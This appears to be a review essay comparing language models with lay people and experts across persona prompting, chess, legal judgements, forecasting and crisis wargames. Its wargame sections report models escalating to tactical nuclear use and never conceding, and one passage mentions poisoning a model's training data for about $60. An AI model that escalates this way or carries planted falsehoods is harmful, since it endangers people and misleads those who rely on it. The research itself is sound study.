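Suppose a test asks for ½ + ⅓. 40 per cent of pupils give the correct answer, 5/6, while 50 per cent add the tops and bottoms separately and answer 2/5. The other 10 per cent split evenly between two further wrong answers. If a model playing a pupil is right 90 per cent of the time and spreads its errors almost evenly, its total variation distance from the pupils is about 0.5. If it deliberately fails 60 per cent of the time but picks its wrong answers at random, its score matches the pupils' but the distance is still 0.3. A teacher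 who practised on this second model would see pupils add the tops and bottoms much less often than in a real class, where half of them do.

Low-skill personas lower accuracy, but often by implausibly little. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested personas with six levels of education, from "uneducated" to graduate. Each step up raised accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points, or about 3.5 points from the lowest level to the highest. The tasks included university-level questions in law, physics and engineering, on which real people with such different schooling would surely differ by much more. In the smaller models and all the Qwen models, accuracy was mostly not significantly related to the persona's education.

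Salewski and colleagues found a much larger effect when they asked ChatGPT to play people of different ages and describe 196 car models. An image-recognition system given these descriptions matched photographs to the right one about 4 per cent of the time when ChatGPT played a "2-year-old" and 54.9 per cent of the time when it played a "20-year-old". The young personas used simpler words and mentioned sounds and shapes. This change in tone removes information, but it does not show that the model can reproduce the mistakes a child of a given age makes.

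Studies of simulated students report both kinds of failure. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase et al., 2026) reviews several of them. In one, teachers who had tutored simulated students complained that the students spoke in uniformly complex language and showed little emotion. Another, a large-scale study, found that models misjudge which questions human learners find difficult and answer well even when told to play struggling students. A third compared simulators with real tutoring conversations and found that prompting did poorly, while fine-tuning did better but remained limited.

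Even a model that plays a persona well at first may drift away from it. Leins and colleagues had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. They ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, and after every four turns a panel of models rated how strongly the student showed symptoms. Repeating the full persona description during the conversation reduced the drift by 35 to 38 per cent, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22 to 27 per cent.

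Instructions written to correct the behaviours that had drifted reduced the drift by 87 per cent. That figure may overstate the method's effect, because the instructions were based on the same ratings used to measure the drift. ADHD is also not a lack of skill, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about simulated beginners. But it shows that a persona can fade in current models within a single conversation.

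### Training on labelled skill

Chess programs can imitate weak players much more convincingly. Maia was a set of neural networks, each trained to predict human moves in online games between players in one rating band. Its successor, Maia-2, replaced these with the single network that Jiao and colleagues studied.

These programs make human mistakes because they are trained to predict the moves of players at a given rating. The penalty is the same as for text, here −log q(move | position, rating), and its average is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often those players choose each move. Suppose that in one position 30 per cent of players rated 1100 find the best move, 50 per cent make the same tempting blunder and 20 per cent play a third move. A model that predicts exactly those shares has an average penalty of 1.03. A model that assigns 90 per cent to the best move and 5 per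 cent to each of the other two has an average penalty of 2.13. Training therefore discourages the model from playing better than players at that rating, and teaches it which mistakes they are likely to make as well as how often they make them.

Telling a model "you are a beginner" helps only as far as the model has already learned what follows those words, and little of that text is likely to be a beginner's actual work. Much of it is probably fiction, advice or role play written by people who are not beginners. Most text also comes without a measured rating of its author's skill. Post-training then generally pushes the model towards correct answers, which works against an instruction to make mistakes.

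Chess is an unusually favourable case, but the comparison still suggests that simulating a novice realistically would require many answers from real novices, each labelled with a measure of skill. Fine-tuning gave better results in the study of tutoring conversations, which fits this explanation.

### Profiles built from observed behaviour

When training is impractical, a prompt can at least describe what people have done instead of who they are. Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, built profiles of past behaviour from three kinds of experiment with real payoffs: public-goods games, in which players decide how much to pay into a shared fund; bargaining among several parties; and games in which players request a sum of money under varying rules.

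The researchers first listed traits that earlier studies suggested might matter. A language model read each participant's record and scored a trait from 0 to 10 only if the record contained direct evidence for it. A separate model then simulated the games with different traits in its prompt. The researchers kept the traits that brought the simulated results closest to human behaviour and tested them on new participants playing under new rules.

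For the public-goods games, they compared how efficiently the simulated and human groups cooperated:

Efficiency = (actual earnings − earnings if nobody contributes) / (earnings if everybody contributes − earnings if nobody contributes)

They learned from 366 of these games and tested on 250 others. In all three families of games, the best single-trait profile predicted the distribution of human results better than no profile or a general-purpose persona. Profiles with every trait had no clear advantage over it, and some traits made predictions worse than using no profile.

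The profiles transferred less well between kinds of game. Traits learned from one family of games sometimes improved simulations of another, but sometimes made them less accurate than simulations without a profile. Each family's own profile always worked best. The study also tested whole groups of new participants, so it does not show whether a profile predicts what the same person will do next. These results suggest that a record of how professionals acted in similar cases would help a model simulate experts more than their job title would, but that the record could stop helping when the task changes.

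### Which changes are reliable

Of tone, accuracy and decisions, prompts reliably change only tone, and even then the persona can fade during a long conversation. Expert prompts do not reliably raise accuracy, and novice prompts often lower it too little or in the wrong way. Prompts can change a model's decisions, sometimes strongly, but the decisions become more like those of the people described only when the description includes information that predicts what those people do. A job title or skill level may provide very little of that information.

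This combination can mislead users, because people often take professional language as a sign of competence. Luz de Araujo and colleagues warn that an expert persona may lead users to overestimate how reliable a model is.

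## Studies in which lay people and experts answered the same questions

Few researchers have put the same questions to lay people, experts and a model, partly because professionals such as judges are hard to recruit. Most of the studies described here concern law or forecasting. "Expert" means different things in the two fields, because researchers can check a forecast against what happened, but no later event shows whether a judge decided an appeal well.

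### A war-crimes appeal

One legal comparison reuses an experiment originally run on people. In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes each to decide a real appeal from an international war-crimes tribunal. They varied one legally relevant factor, whether an earlier decision (the precedent) supported or conflicted with the lower court's ruling, and one legally irrelevant factor, whether the file portrayed the defendant sympathetically or unsympathetically.

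Combining the two factors, precedent and sympathy for the defendant, gives four versions of the case, so researchers can measure each factor's effect separately. Suppose judges uphold an unsympathetic defendant's conviction 90 per cent of the time when precedent supports it and 50 per cent when it does not, and that the figures for a sympathetic defendant are 70 and 30 per cent. Precedent then changes the rate by 40 percentage points and sympathy changes it by 20. A judge who considered only the law, an approach lawyers call formalism, would respond to precedent but not to sympathy.

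In a survey, law professors predicted that precedent would matter more to judges' decisions than the defendant's character. Spamann and Klöhn detected no effect of precedent, but the judges' decisions were strongly associated with sympathy. The researchers also gave the case to 91 students from elite American law schools. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) reports that the students' decisions were strongly associated with the law and not with sympathy.

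The later paper counts 31 judges, a small sample for this design. The test of precedent compares about 15 judges with 16 others. If roughly half of them upheld the conviction, the margin of error on the difference would be about 35 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The evidence that judges differed from students is stronger, because a direct statistical test strongly rejected the hypothesis that the two groups decided alike.

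Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, put the same appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions but sympathy did not, so it resembled the students rather than the judges. Posner and Saran then tried to make it behave more like a judge, for example by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule or by explicitly telling it to consider sympathy. Even when GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts, it dismissed them as legally irrelevant. Posner and Saran reported "little success" with such prompts in January 2025, and no success in their revised abstract.

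*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) is a short summary of the study, written by Anthropic's model Claude and lightly edited by Posner and Saran. It suggests that formalism is deeply embedded in the tested model's architecture. The experiment shows only that several prompts failed on one model, and post-training could explain that failure just as well.

The result could mean that GPT-4o had the skill of a novice. Posner and Saran give some support to this reading, since few people would consider the students qualified to be judges. If experienced judges are better at the job, a model that decides like a student lacks something those judges have, perhaps a sense of when following precedent strictly would be unjust.

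Elite law students are not a lay baseline, because they have had legal training. Spamann and Klöhn describe the influence of sympathy on the judges as bias. GPT-4o did not match the judges' behaviour, but by the law professors' expectations, it and the students behaved more as judges are supposed to than the judges did.

### Choosing which state's law applies

Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a newer model and a more technical problem. A driver has an accident while giving a friend a lift, and the friend is injured. Participants acted as a judge in Wyoming or South Dakota and decided whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed the claim. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, the study varied where the accident took place, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the judge had to apply a rule or a standard.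 A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves more to the judge's discretion than a rule, such as a speed limit.

GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time. The 61 US federal judges it was compared with gave inconsistent answers and occasionally made factual or legal errors. As expected, the judges followed the law more often under a legal rule than under a legal standard, but the difference was not statistically significant. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also followed the law in every condition, but some other models did not.

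The main difficulty is deciding what counts as correct. Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, but they acknowledge that a judge who departs from the obvious reading of a standard may be using the discretion it allows. That explanation is much weaker when the judge is applying a rule, and it does not cover misreading the facts. Some of GPT-5's advantage therefore seems to reflect skill at applying law, even if some of it comes from how the researchers scored discretion.

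Consistent rule-following could be typical of students, experts or neither. In a 2026 lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner again compared the models to students and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" The war-crimes experiment supports that comparison because students decided the same case. The choice-of-law results cover only judges and models, so they don't show whether students would have matched GPT-5. Students might have tried to follow the law and still misapplied it. An error-free record on a technical question looks more like the work of a careful specialist, such as a clerk who researches the law for a judge, but nobody tested that either.

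A larger study suggests that language models often behave like neither lay people nor experts. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges. Their six experiments used short case descriptions and produced about 50,000 decisions. The human participants balanced legal rules against what seemed just in the particular case, whereas the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to decide by justice.

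Both kinds of instruction produced rigid decisions, so these models did not simply have a fixed preference for rules. They seem to have let the instruction determine which considerations counted, much as a well-trained assistant does with any clear instruction. That would explain why they matched neither human group. However, Katz and Zamir found that two approaches that failed in *Judge AI* had some effect. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict a judge's decision instead of making their own, made them somewhat less formalist, though still far more rigid than people.

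The models' decisions also varied much less than people's. Less variation is usually an advantage in court, since people with identical cases should get the same result. But if judges would split 60 to 40 on a hard case and a model always decides with the majority, its decisions don't show that the case is close, and the party that 40 per cent of judges would have favoured always loses.

Short case descriptions are also a limited test of judging. Holste and Spamann (2025), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, argue that experiments plausibly generalise to real courts only if they are fairly realistic and, in particular, use real judges. They add that in most experiments, lay people behave very differently from judges on specifically legal tasks. This difference makes law a good field for distinguishing the lay and expert baselines, but it also means that studies cannot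 use lay people or students in place of judges.

### Hidden fees, negligence and consent

Courts often ask what a reasonable person would have done or understood. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) examined whether models could help judges estimate what ordinary people think. A model that answered like a lawyer would be of little use for this.

One of Arbel's three studies had both lay and expert baselines. It reused a survey by Furth-Matzkin and Sommers about a consumer who is told there is no fee, then finds a $2.99 charge every time a payment is processed. Only the fine print authorises the charge. Lay people and legal professionals had rated, from 1 to 7, how far the consumer consented, how fair the charge was and how likely a court was to enforce it. Arbel put the same questions to eight models, including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1, with and without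 persona prompts.

He averaged each model's ratings and measured their distance from each human group:

d = √((difference in consent)² + (difference in fairness)² + (difference in enforceability)²)

When given personas, five of the eight models were closer to lay people, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium were closer to the professionals. If each model were equally likely to fall on either side, five or more would be closer to lay people 36 per cent of the time, so this count is very weak evidence that models in general resemble lay people.

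The single distance also hides differences between the questions. Suppose lay people average 4 for consent, 3 for fairness and 5.5 for enforceability, professionals average 3, 2.5 and 4, and a model averages 3.5, 2.2 and 5.3. The model is 0.96 from lay people and 1.42 from professionals, although its fairness rating is closer to the professionals'. Arbel's actual results had a similar pattern. On average, the models were close to lay people on enforceability, about midway between the groups on consent, and significantly harsher than lay people on fairness.

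Lay people tend to overestimate how binding such charges are. The models' answers on enforceability, the question closest to having a legally correct answer, matched what may be a lay misconception. But the law is not entirely settled, and some courts might not consider the practice deceptive.

Arbel also emphasises that all eight models ranked enforceability highest and fairness lowest, as lay people did. The professionals gave the same ranking, so the ranking can't show which group the models resembled. It is also unclear who the professionals were, because Arbel's main text describes legally trained people from Harvard and Yale Law Schools, while a footnote mentions clerks in California courts. Models that agree with one of these groups might not agree with the other.

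Persona prompts describing members of the general public moved six of the eight models closer to lay people, as intended, but the shift was small (about 0.3 points on each question) and only just statistically significant. The prompts did not significantly change the models' distance from the professionals.

Arbel's other two studies used only lay people as a baseline, but in both, their judgements depart from legal textbooks. The first repeated an experiment by Jaeger on negligence, the legal term for carelessness that makes someone liable for harm. Textbooks emphasise whether a precaution was worth its cost, but Jaeger's participants cared much more about whether other people took it. The table shows how much harsher ratings became, on a 21-point scale, when a neglected precaution was common instead of rare and when it was cheap instead of expensive.

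| Respondents | Effect of common practice | Effect of low cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.98 | 1.11 | 4.5 |
| Models with personas | 9.71 | 4.41 | 2.2 |
| Models without personas | 8.50 | 6.75 | 1.3 |

Like people, the models gave more weight to common practice than to cost, but the effect of common practice was about twice as large in the models as in people, and the effect of cost about four times as large. The ratios suggest that models without personas weighed the two almost equally and so came closer to the textbook answer than people did. The human ratio is uncertain because the effect of cost on people was not statistically significant and could have been as high as 2.56 points, though that is still well below the models' average.

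In the second experiment, based on work by Sommers, a shop assistant lies to a customer who is buying something mainly to earn reward points. The lie is either about what the product is or about whether the purchase earns points. People thought the lie about points mattered more to the customer, yet they rated his consent higher in that version, whereas legal doctrine would predict less consent. Seven of the eight models reproduced this difference in consent, but it averaged only 0.35 scale points, compared with 1.04 in people. The models also rated consent much lower than people did in both versions.

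These experiments are stronger evidence that models have learned lay patterns of judgement than that models give the same answers as lay people. Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying what matters to people than at estimating how much it matters. A regulator could use a model to choose which of two warnings to test on the public, but not to estimate how many people would misunderstand a warning.

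Some lawyers reject even this use. At a panel described in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?*, one speaker argued that models fail an "ordinary reader" test because their design involves random and arbitrary choices. She also cited research suggesting that someone could plant a false idea in a model's training data for as little as $60. This objection concerns whether a court can trust the method, not whether its answers match people's on average. A planted falsehood could mislead every simulated respondent at once, whereas a survey of real people does not depend on a single set of training data.

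### Forecasting real events

Forecasting gives a clearer test of skill because researchers can compare each answer with what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score:

B = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here n is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

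*ForecastBench* (2024) used this score to compare models with the general public and with superforecasters, who have exceptional records of accurate forecasting. Its questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and from data sets that track world events. On a set of 200 questions, the superforecasters scored 0.096 and the public 0.121. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122, almost the same as the public and significantly worse than the superforecasters.

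That score overstates the model's forecasting ability, because the best-performing models had access to the human forecast for questions from prediction markets. The best model without it did worse, scoring 0.136. Models also struggled with questions about combinations of events. When *ForecastBench* included these, the best model, GPT-4o, scored 0.130, while the public scored 0.096 and the superforecasters 0.076.

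However, a model that matches the public's score is probably better than most members of the public. According to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), each participant answered 20 randomly chosen questions, and the researchers combined the answers. The public baseline is the median forecast, which tends to be more accurate than a typical individual's. For example, if three people give probabilities of 90, 60 and 30 per cent to an event that happens, their individual scores average 0.22, but the median forecast of 60 per cent scores 0.16. Similarly, a system that reaches "superforecaster level" has matched a group of experts rather than a single expert.

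*AIA Forecaster* (November 2025) reported that a system built on language models performed indistinguishably from superforecasters on ForecastBench. This is a large change from the 2024 result, though the system was designed for forecasting and is not an ordinary assistant. It might also still be somewhat less accurate than the superforecasters. The 95 per cent confidence interval for their original score ran from 0.076 to 0.116, so a small difference might not have been statistically significant.

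*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) compared OpenAI's o3 with ten forecasters whom the forecasting website Metaculus hired for their good records. It reports a score of 0.1352 for o3 and 0.0225 for the experts (lower is better), and concludes that the experts were far better. But 0.0225 is the experts' median score across 157 questions. Their mean score was 0.1573, which is worse than o3's score, so the apparent winner depends on which statistic is used for the experts.

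Median and mean scores can differ greatly because most forecasts turn out fairly well and a few go badly wrong. If a forecaster gives the eventual outcome a probability of 85 per cent on eight questions and 15 per cent on two, their median score is 0.0225 and their mean is 0.1625. Brier scores are normally means. If o3's score is also a mean, o3 did slightly better than the experts, although the difference is small enough to be chance. The experts also answered only some of the questions put to the models, which makes the comparison less direct.

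The choice of experts also matters, because superforecasters are chosen for their forecasting records rather than their credentials. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose work popularised the term, found in earlier research that professional experts on politics often forecast poorly. A model could therefore match a panel of specialists on political questions and still forecast much less accurately than the best forecasters.

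Superforecasters often give probabilities to the nearest percentage point, while typical forecasters prefer multiples of ten. A model can easily imitate this habit and may look more expert if it answers "37 per cent" instead of "40 per cent", but the extra precision does not by itself make the forecast better.

### Dilemmas in research ethics

Style has no effect on the score in *ForecastBench*, but it was a problem in *Are LLMs Complicated Ethical Dilemma Analyzers?* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which scored models partly on how closely their wording resembled an expert's. The study used ethical dilemmas about matters such as authorship, misconduct and informed consent in scientific research. It compared published expert opinions with written answers from four non-experts and four models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

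The models' average scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.45 on a scale where 1 is the closest resemblance. They scored higher than the non-experts on similarity of wording but about the same on similarity of meaning, which suggests that some of the models' apparent expertise lay in how they wrote. The models scored lowest, from 0.25 to 0.30, on the part of the answer that proposed what to do.

The method probably favoured the models. Du and colleagues had language models reorganise the expert opinions into five sections before comparing them, which may have made the experts' text more like a model's. The four non-experts wrote much shorter answers and were too few to represent the public. Even a perfect measure of similarity would show agreement with only one expert opinion per case, and ethicists may disagree.

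### Correct answers, textbooks and practice

The table compares the studies by whether anyone could check the answers and by what distinguished the human groups.

| Study | Could answers be checked? | Difference between human groups | Models' behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Judge AI* | Only against formal law | Judges responded to sympathy, students to precedent | Like students |
| *Silicon Formalism* | Only against formal law | Judges only | More consistent than judges |
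| Katz and Zamir | No | Both groups balanced law and justice | Like neither group |
| Arbel, hidden fees | Partly, on enforceability | Lay people saw more consent and enforceability | Mixed |
| *ForecastBench* (2024) | Yes | Superforecasters were more accurate | Scored like the public's median |
| *AIA Forecaster* | Yes | Superforecasters were more accurate | Scored like superforecasters |

In forecasting, a model that becomes more accurate gets closer to the experts' score, whether or not it reasons as they do. Greater ability does not have the same effect in law. GPT-4o already ignored sympathy, and the more capable GPT-5 applied the law without error, while the judges made errors. The two models were given different tasks, so the results do not establish a trend, but nothing in them suggests that better models will decide as judges do.

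The beauty contest game shows how the textbook answer can differ from a skilled player's. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The average can't exceed 100, so no guess above 67 makes sense. If everyone realises this, no guess above 44 makes sense either, and repeating the argument leads to 0, the textbook answer. But if the other players average 36, the winning guess is 24. A model that answers 36 imitates typical players, one that answers 0 gives the textbook answer, and one that answers 24 has predicted what the others will do. A game theorist might answer 0 or 24, depending on who else is playing.

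Professional judgement may resemble this game when it depends on both formal theory and knowledge of how people behave. In one of the law experiments, models followed the formal theory and ignored sympathy, which did influence judges. In another, they departed from the theory by giving more weight to common practice than to cost when assessing negligence, as lay people do.

What people write down could explain both results. Posner says that models learn the "official story" of law from judicial opinions, which give legal reasons for decisions and leave out other influences on the judge. Arbel suggests that models have learned about negligence from the way ordinary people discuss careless behaviour. A model would then learn a profession's formal account of its work when its members write mainly about rules, and lay patterns when the public writes freely about the subject. Neither study examined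 the training data, so this explanation is untested.

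## Crisis wargames played by models and by security experts

Researchers compare models with people in wargames because so few crises between nuclear powers have happened. They cannot check advice given in such a crisis the way they can check a forecast against events or a legal decision against the law.

### A confrontation in the Taiwan Strait

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues had experts and models play the same crisis separately. The 214 experts (the earlier abstract, from October 2024, gives 107) came from the armed forces, intelligence, government and universities. They formed 48 teams, and each team played the deputy cabinet officials who advise an American president.

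In the scenario, Chinese militia boats harass an American aircraft carrier group near the Taiwan Strait and fire light weapons at one of its helicopters. The president's priorities are, in order, to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalating the crisis. In the first move, the team recommends when the ships may fire and how far to rely on a new AI defence system that can choose targets and fire without a human. In the second move, the AI system has caused heavy Chinese casualties regardless of what the team recommended, and the team plans a response. The two moves offer 21 actions, from diplomacy to invasion, and a team can select several. The designers built the game so that no choice is best.

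The game had eight versions, which differed in the AI system's accuracy, the crew's training and China's attitude in the second move. For each version, a model simulated ten teams of six, making 80 games per configuration. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all now several generations old. A single model received the briefing and the backgrounds of all six players, wrote their conversation and then recorded the team's choices. It was instructed to match human behaviour as accurately as possible.

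The models' overall patterns of choices overlapped with the experts' and differed from random ones. This is weak evidence of resemblance, since anyone who understood the briefing would also differ from a random player. Stronger evidence is that China's attitude changed the choices of the experts, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, while the system's accuracy and the crew's training did not. GPT-3.5's choices changed with both China's attitude and the crew's training.

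The researchers tested whether models and experts chose each of the 21 actions at significantly different rates. They found no significant difference on 16 actions for GPT-3.5, the oldest model, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. There could still be sizeable gaps on some of these actions, because the margin of error in comparing 48 expert teams with 80 simulated games would be about 18 percentage points if half of the expert teams chose an action.

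The count also weights every action equally. GPT-3.5 ordered the ships to fire at nearby Chinese vessels in more games than either newer model did, a gap of 23 percentage points, and the gap for calling up reserves or a draft was over 50 points. Those choices matter more in a crisis than whether a team gathers domestic intelligence.

All three models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, so they were not simply more aggressive. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to recommend letting the AI system pick targets, as long as a human decided whether to fire. In the second move, all three favoured expanding defence production, and GPT-4o also favoured covert operations.

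Including the president's priorities raised GPT-3.5's likelihood of firing at Chinese vessels by 17 points, even though one priority was to avoid escalation. It lowered GPT-4's likelihood of choosing each of two orders to hold fire by 24 points. The models may have given most weight to the first priority, protecting American lives, as the briefing asked. In the second move, the priorities made no significant difference.

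### Simulated discussions and personalities

Lamparth and colleagues also varied how much dialogue the model wrote before choosing its actions. They measured aggressiveness as the number of aggressive actions minus the number of de-escalatory ones, scaled by the total number of actions. More dialogue led to more aggressive choices. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less aggressive than the experts when they answered directly, so adding dialogue brought them closer to the experts. GPT-4o tended to become more aggressive than the experts.

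Dialogue also led the simulated teams to choose more actions in total, which made them less like the experts. The researchers settled on about 1,050 words of dialogue per move for the main comparison after seeing these results, so part of the reported agreement may depend on that choice.

The simulated conversations were unlike human ones. In the published samples, almost every player spoke exactly once and stated a preferred option, and players rarely disagreed. The researchers call this a "farcical harmony", and it persisted when the prompt told the players to reach an agreement by arguing. GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote better discussions than GPT-3.5, and the researchers expect more capable models to improve further.

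Changing the simulated players' age, gender and professional background made no significant difference to the models' decisions, so the researchers tried extremes and described everyone on a team as either "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths". Even these descriptions did not significantly change any model's choices in either move. Persona prompts have changed models' decisions in other experiments. The results may differ because one model here had to write for six people and then report a joint decision. The researchers leave open whether models that each played one person would do better.

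A final test measured whether a team that was aggressive in the first move was also aggressive in the second. The table gives the estimated probability of aggressive behaviour in the second move.

| Players | After aggressive first move | After de-escalatory first move | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.26 |
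| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.14 |

All the players were fairly consistent, but restraint in the first move predicted later restraint better for the experts and GPT-4 than for the other two models. GPT-4 was closest to the experts on this measure, whereas GPT-3.5 had matched them on the most actions. The estimate for the experts was 0.65, plus or minus about 0.14.

The high probabilities partly reflect how the researchers classified the actions. Of the 14 actions in the second move, they counted only diplomacy and economic incentives as de-escalatory. Defending oneself, deterring an attack and gathering foreign intelligence all counted as aggressive. The researchers acknowledge that the classification is subjective and use it only to compare players with one another.

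### The missing lay baseline

The experiment shows that the models differed from experts on many actions, but not that they behaved like average people, because no lay people played this game.

The agreement between models and experts is equally hard to interpret. It may not be evidence of expertise, because the briefing suggests certain responses to any careful reader, and untrained players might have matched the experts on the same actions.

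The expert baseline also has limits. The players leaned towards an American perspective, and people who work in national security have not necessarily managed a confrontation at sea. The players also knew they were playing a game. Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, note in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) that wargames strongly bias human players towards action in a way that doesn't match reality. A model could therefore match the experts' choices in a game and still act more readily than officials would in a real crisis.

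### Nuclear crises between models

Other studies have models play only against one another. An influential early example is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), in which models picked their moves from a fixed list. Lamparth and colleagues summarise it as finding that models acting independently could fall into arms races and tended to escalate.

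In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in all.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions formed a ladder from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only verbal descriptions, without numbers or a ranking. The simulation occasionally replaced an action with a more escalatory one to represent an accident, and only the side that had the accident knew.

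In 95 per cent of games, at least one side escalated to using tactical nuclear weapons, meaning those used on the battlefield. In 76 per cent, the crisis escalated to threats of strategic strikes, meaning large-scale attacks that could destroy an enemy's cities. The models differed considerably, as the table shows.

| Model | Reached tactical use (% of games) | Reached strategic threats (%) | Reached all-out nuclear war (%) |
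|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86 | 64 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79 | 29 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64 | 36 | 14 |

These figures count the highest rung each model reached on a ladder that ranks a strategic threat above using tactical weapons. A model that went straight to the threat would seem to count as having used tactical weapons, so the true rate of use may be somewhat lower. Accidents also inflate the figures. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

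The models never chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent, even when they were losing. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions, which included both threats and attacks.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when the scenario set a deadline. Without a deadline, it reached the tactical level in 17 per cent of its games and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it reached that level in every game and won 75 per cent of them. These percentages come from only six appearances without a deadline and eight with one, counting both sides of its game against itself. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, such as a race for resources or fear of a first strike, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of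 time pressure from the effect of the story.

He suggests that training on human preferences made GPT-5.2 less likely to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat outweighed this effect. Even when it made its most extreme choices, the model described its attacks as limited to military targets. However, he had no access to the details of its training and acknowledges that other differences between the models could explain the pattern.

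Payne interprets the games as evidence that models treat tactical nuclear weapons as one more step in a conflict and see all-out war as the limit. Human leaders have refrained from any use of nuclear weapons since 1945. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), a summary for general readers, he adds that the models expressed little horror at all-out nuclear war, although the simulation had reminded them of its consequences.

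No people played these games, so the comparison with human leaders relies on history. That record is short, and Payne points out that it contains no case of nuclear use in a crisis between great powers. Payne adds that the norm against first use may look stronger than it is because no crisis has tested it enough. Experts playing the same game, with the same goals and the same escalation ladder, might well have used nuclear weapons more often than real leaders have. They might also have made occasional concessions, which the models never did.

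### The dispute over why models escalate

Panda and Reddie (2026), specialists in nuclear policy and wargaming, objected to how commentators interpreted these results. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, they argue that calling such simulations wargaming is a category error. In their view, a wargame is a method for studying how people reason under pressure, and much of its value comes from what the players say afterwards about their decisions. A game between models produces data about models and provides little evidence about how a war controlled by humans would unfold.

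This objection weakens the case for using such games to predict what governments will do, but it leaves most of the study intact because Payne also presents it as research on how models reason. Panda and Reddie credit him with more caution than the headlines showed. To study whose behaviour models reproduce, researchers need data about models and human data to compare it with.

Panda and Reddie also suggest that the escalation comes from an imbalance in the models' training text. Classic works on nuclear strategy, such as those by Thomas Schelling and Herman Kahn, analyse threats, commitment and resolve. Much less has been written about how to calm an intense war or accept a defeat. Public statements add to the imbalance, because deterrence works only if adversaries believe a threat, so governments overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Officials discuss their doubts privately,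 and those discussions rarely become training text.

The explanation is plausible, though Panda and Reddie admit that reasoning about how models weigh such texts is uncertain. Models are also trained on a great deal of writing about the horror of nuclear war, including histories of Hiroshima and novels about its aftermath, so the explanation works only if they draw on strategic writing in particular when they play. That could happen, because a base model continues a text in the manner of whoever seems to be writing it, and a prompt full of strategic terms reads as if a strategist wrote it. Payne notes that his prompts mentioned "escalation control" and an "action rung" but did not explain the theory behind these terms.

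However, training text alone can't explain the differences between models. All three developers presumably used much the same public literature on strategy, yet GPT-5.2 was far more restrained than the others in games without a deadline. It escalated readily when there was one. Post-training and the design of the game must explain some of the behaviour.

Panda and Reddie also seem to misread the study on this point. They say its hypothesis is that human feedback makes models tend to escalate, but Payne suggests that it produced GPT-5.2's restraint.

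League and Dawson propose that the escalation comes from the goals a game gives its players. They had models play two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own agendas and avoided war, although with some nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red also had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, without demonstrations. In the third, the researchers gave Red the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the game led to nuclear use.

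League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and acknowledge that this can establish little. Their games also differed from Payne's in at least two ways, since the players had no assigned goals at first and could write any move instead of choosing from a list. They say they do not know which difference mattered.

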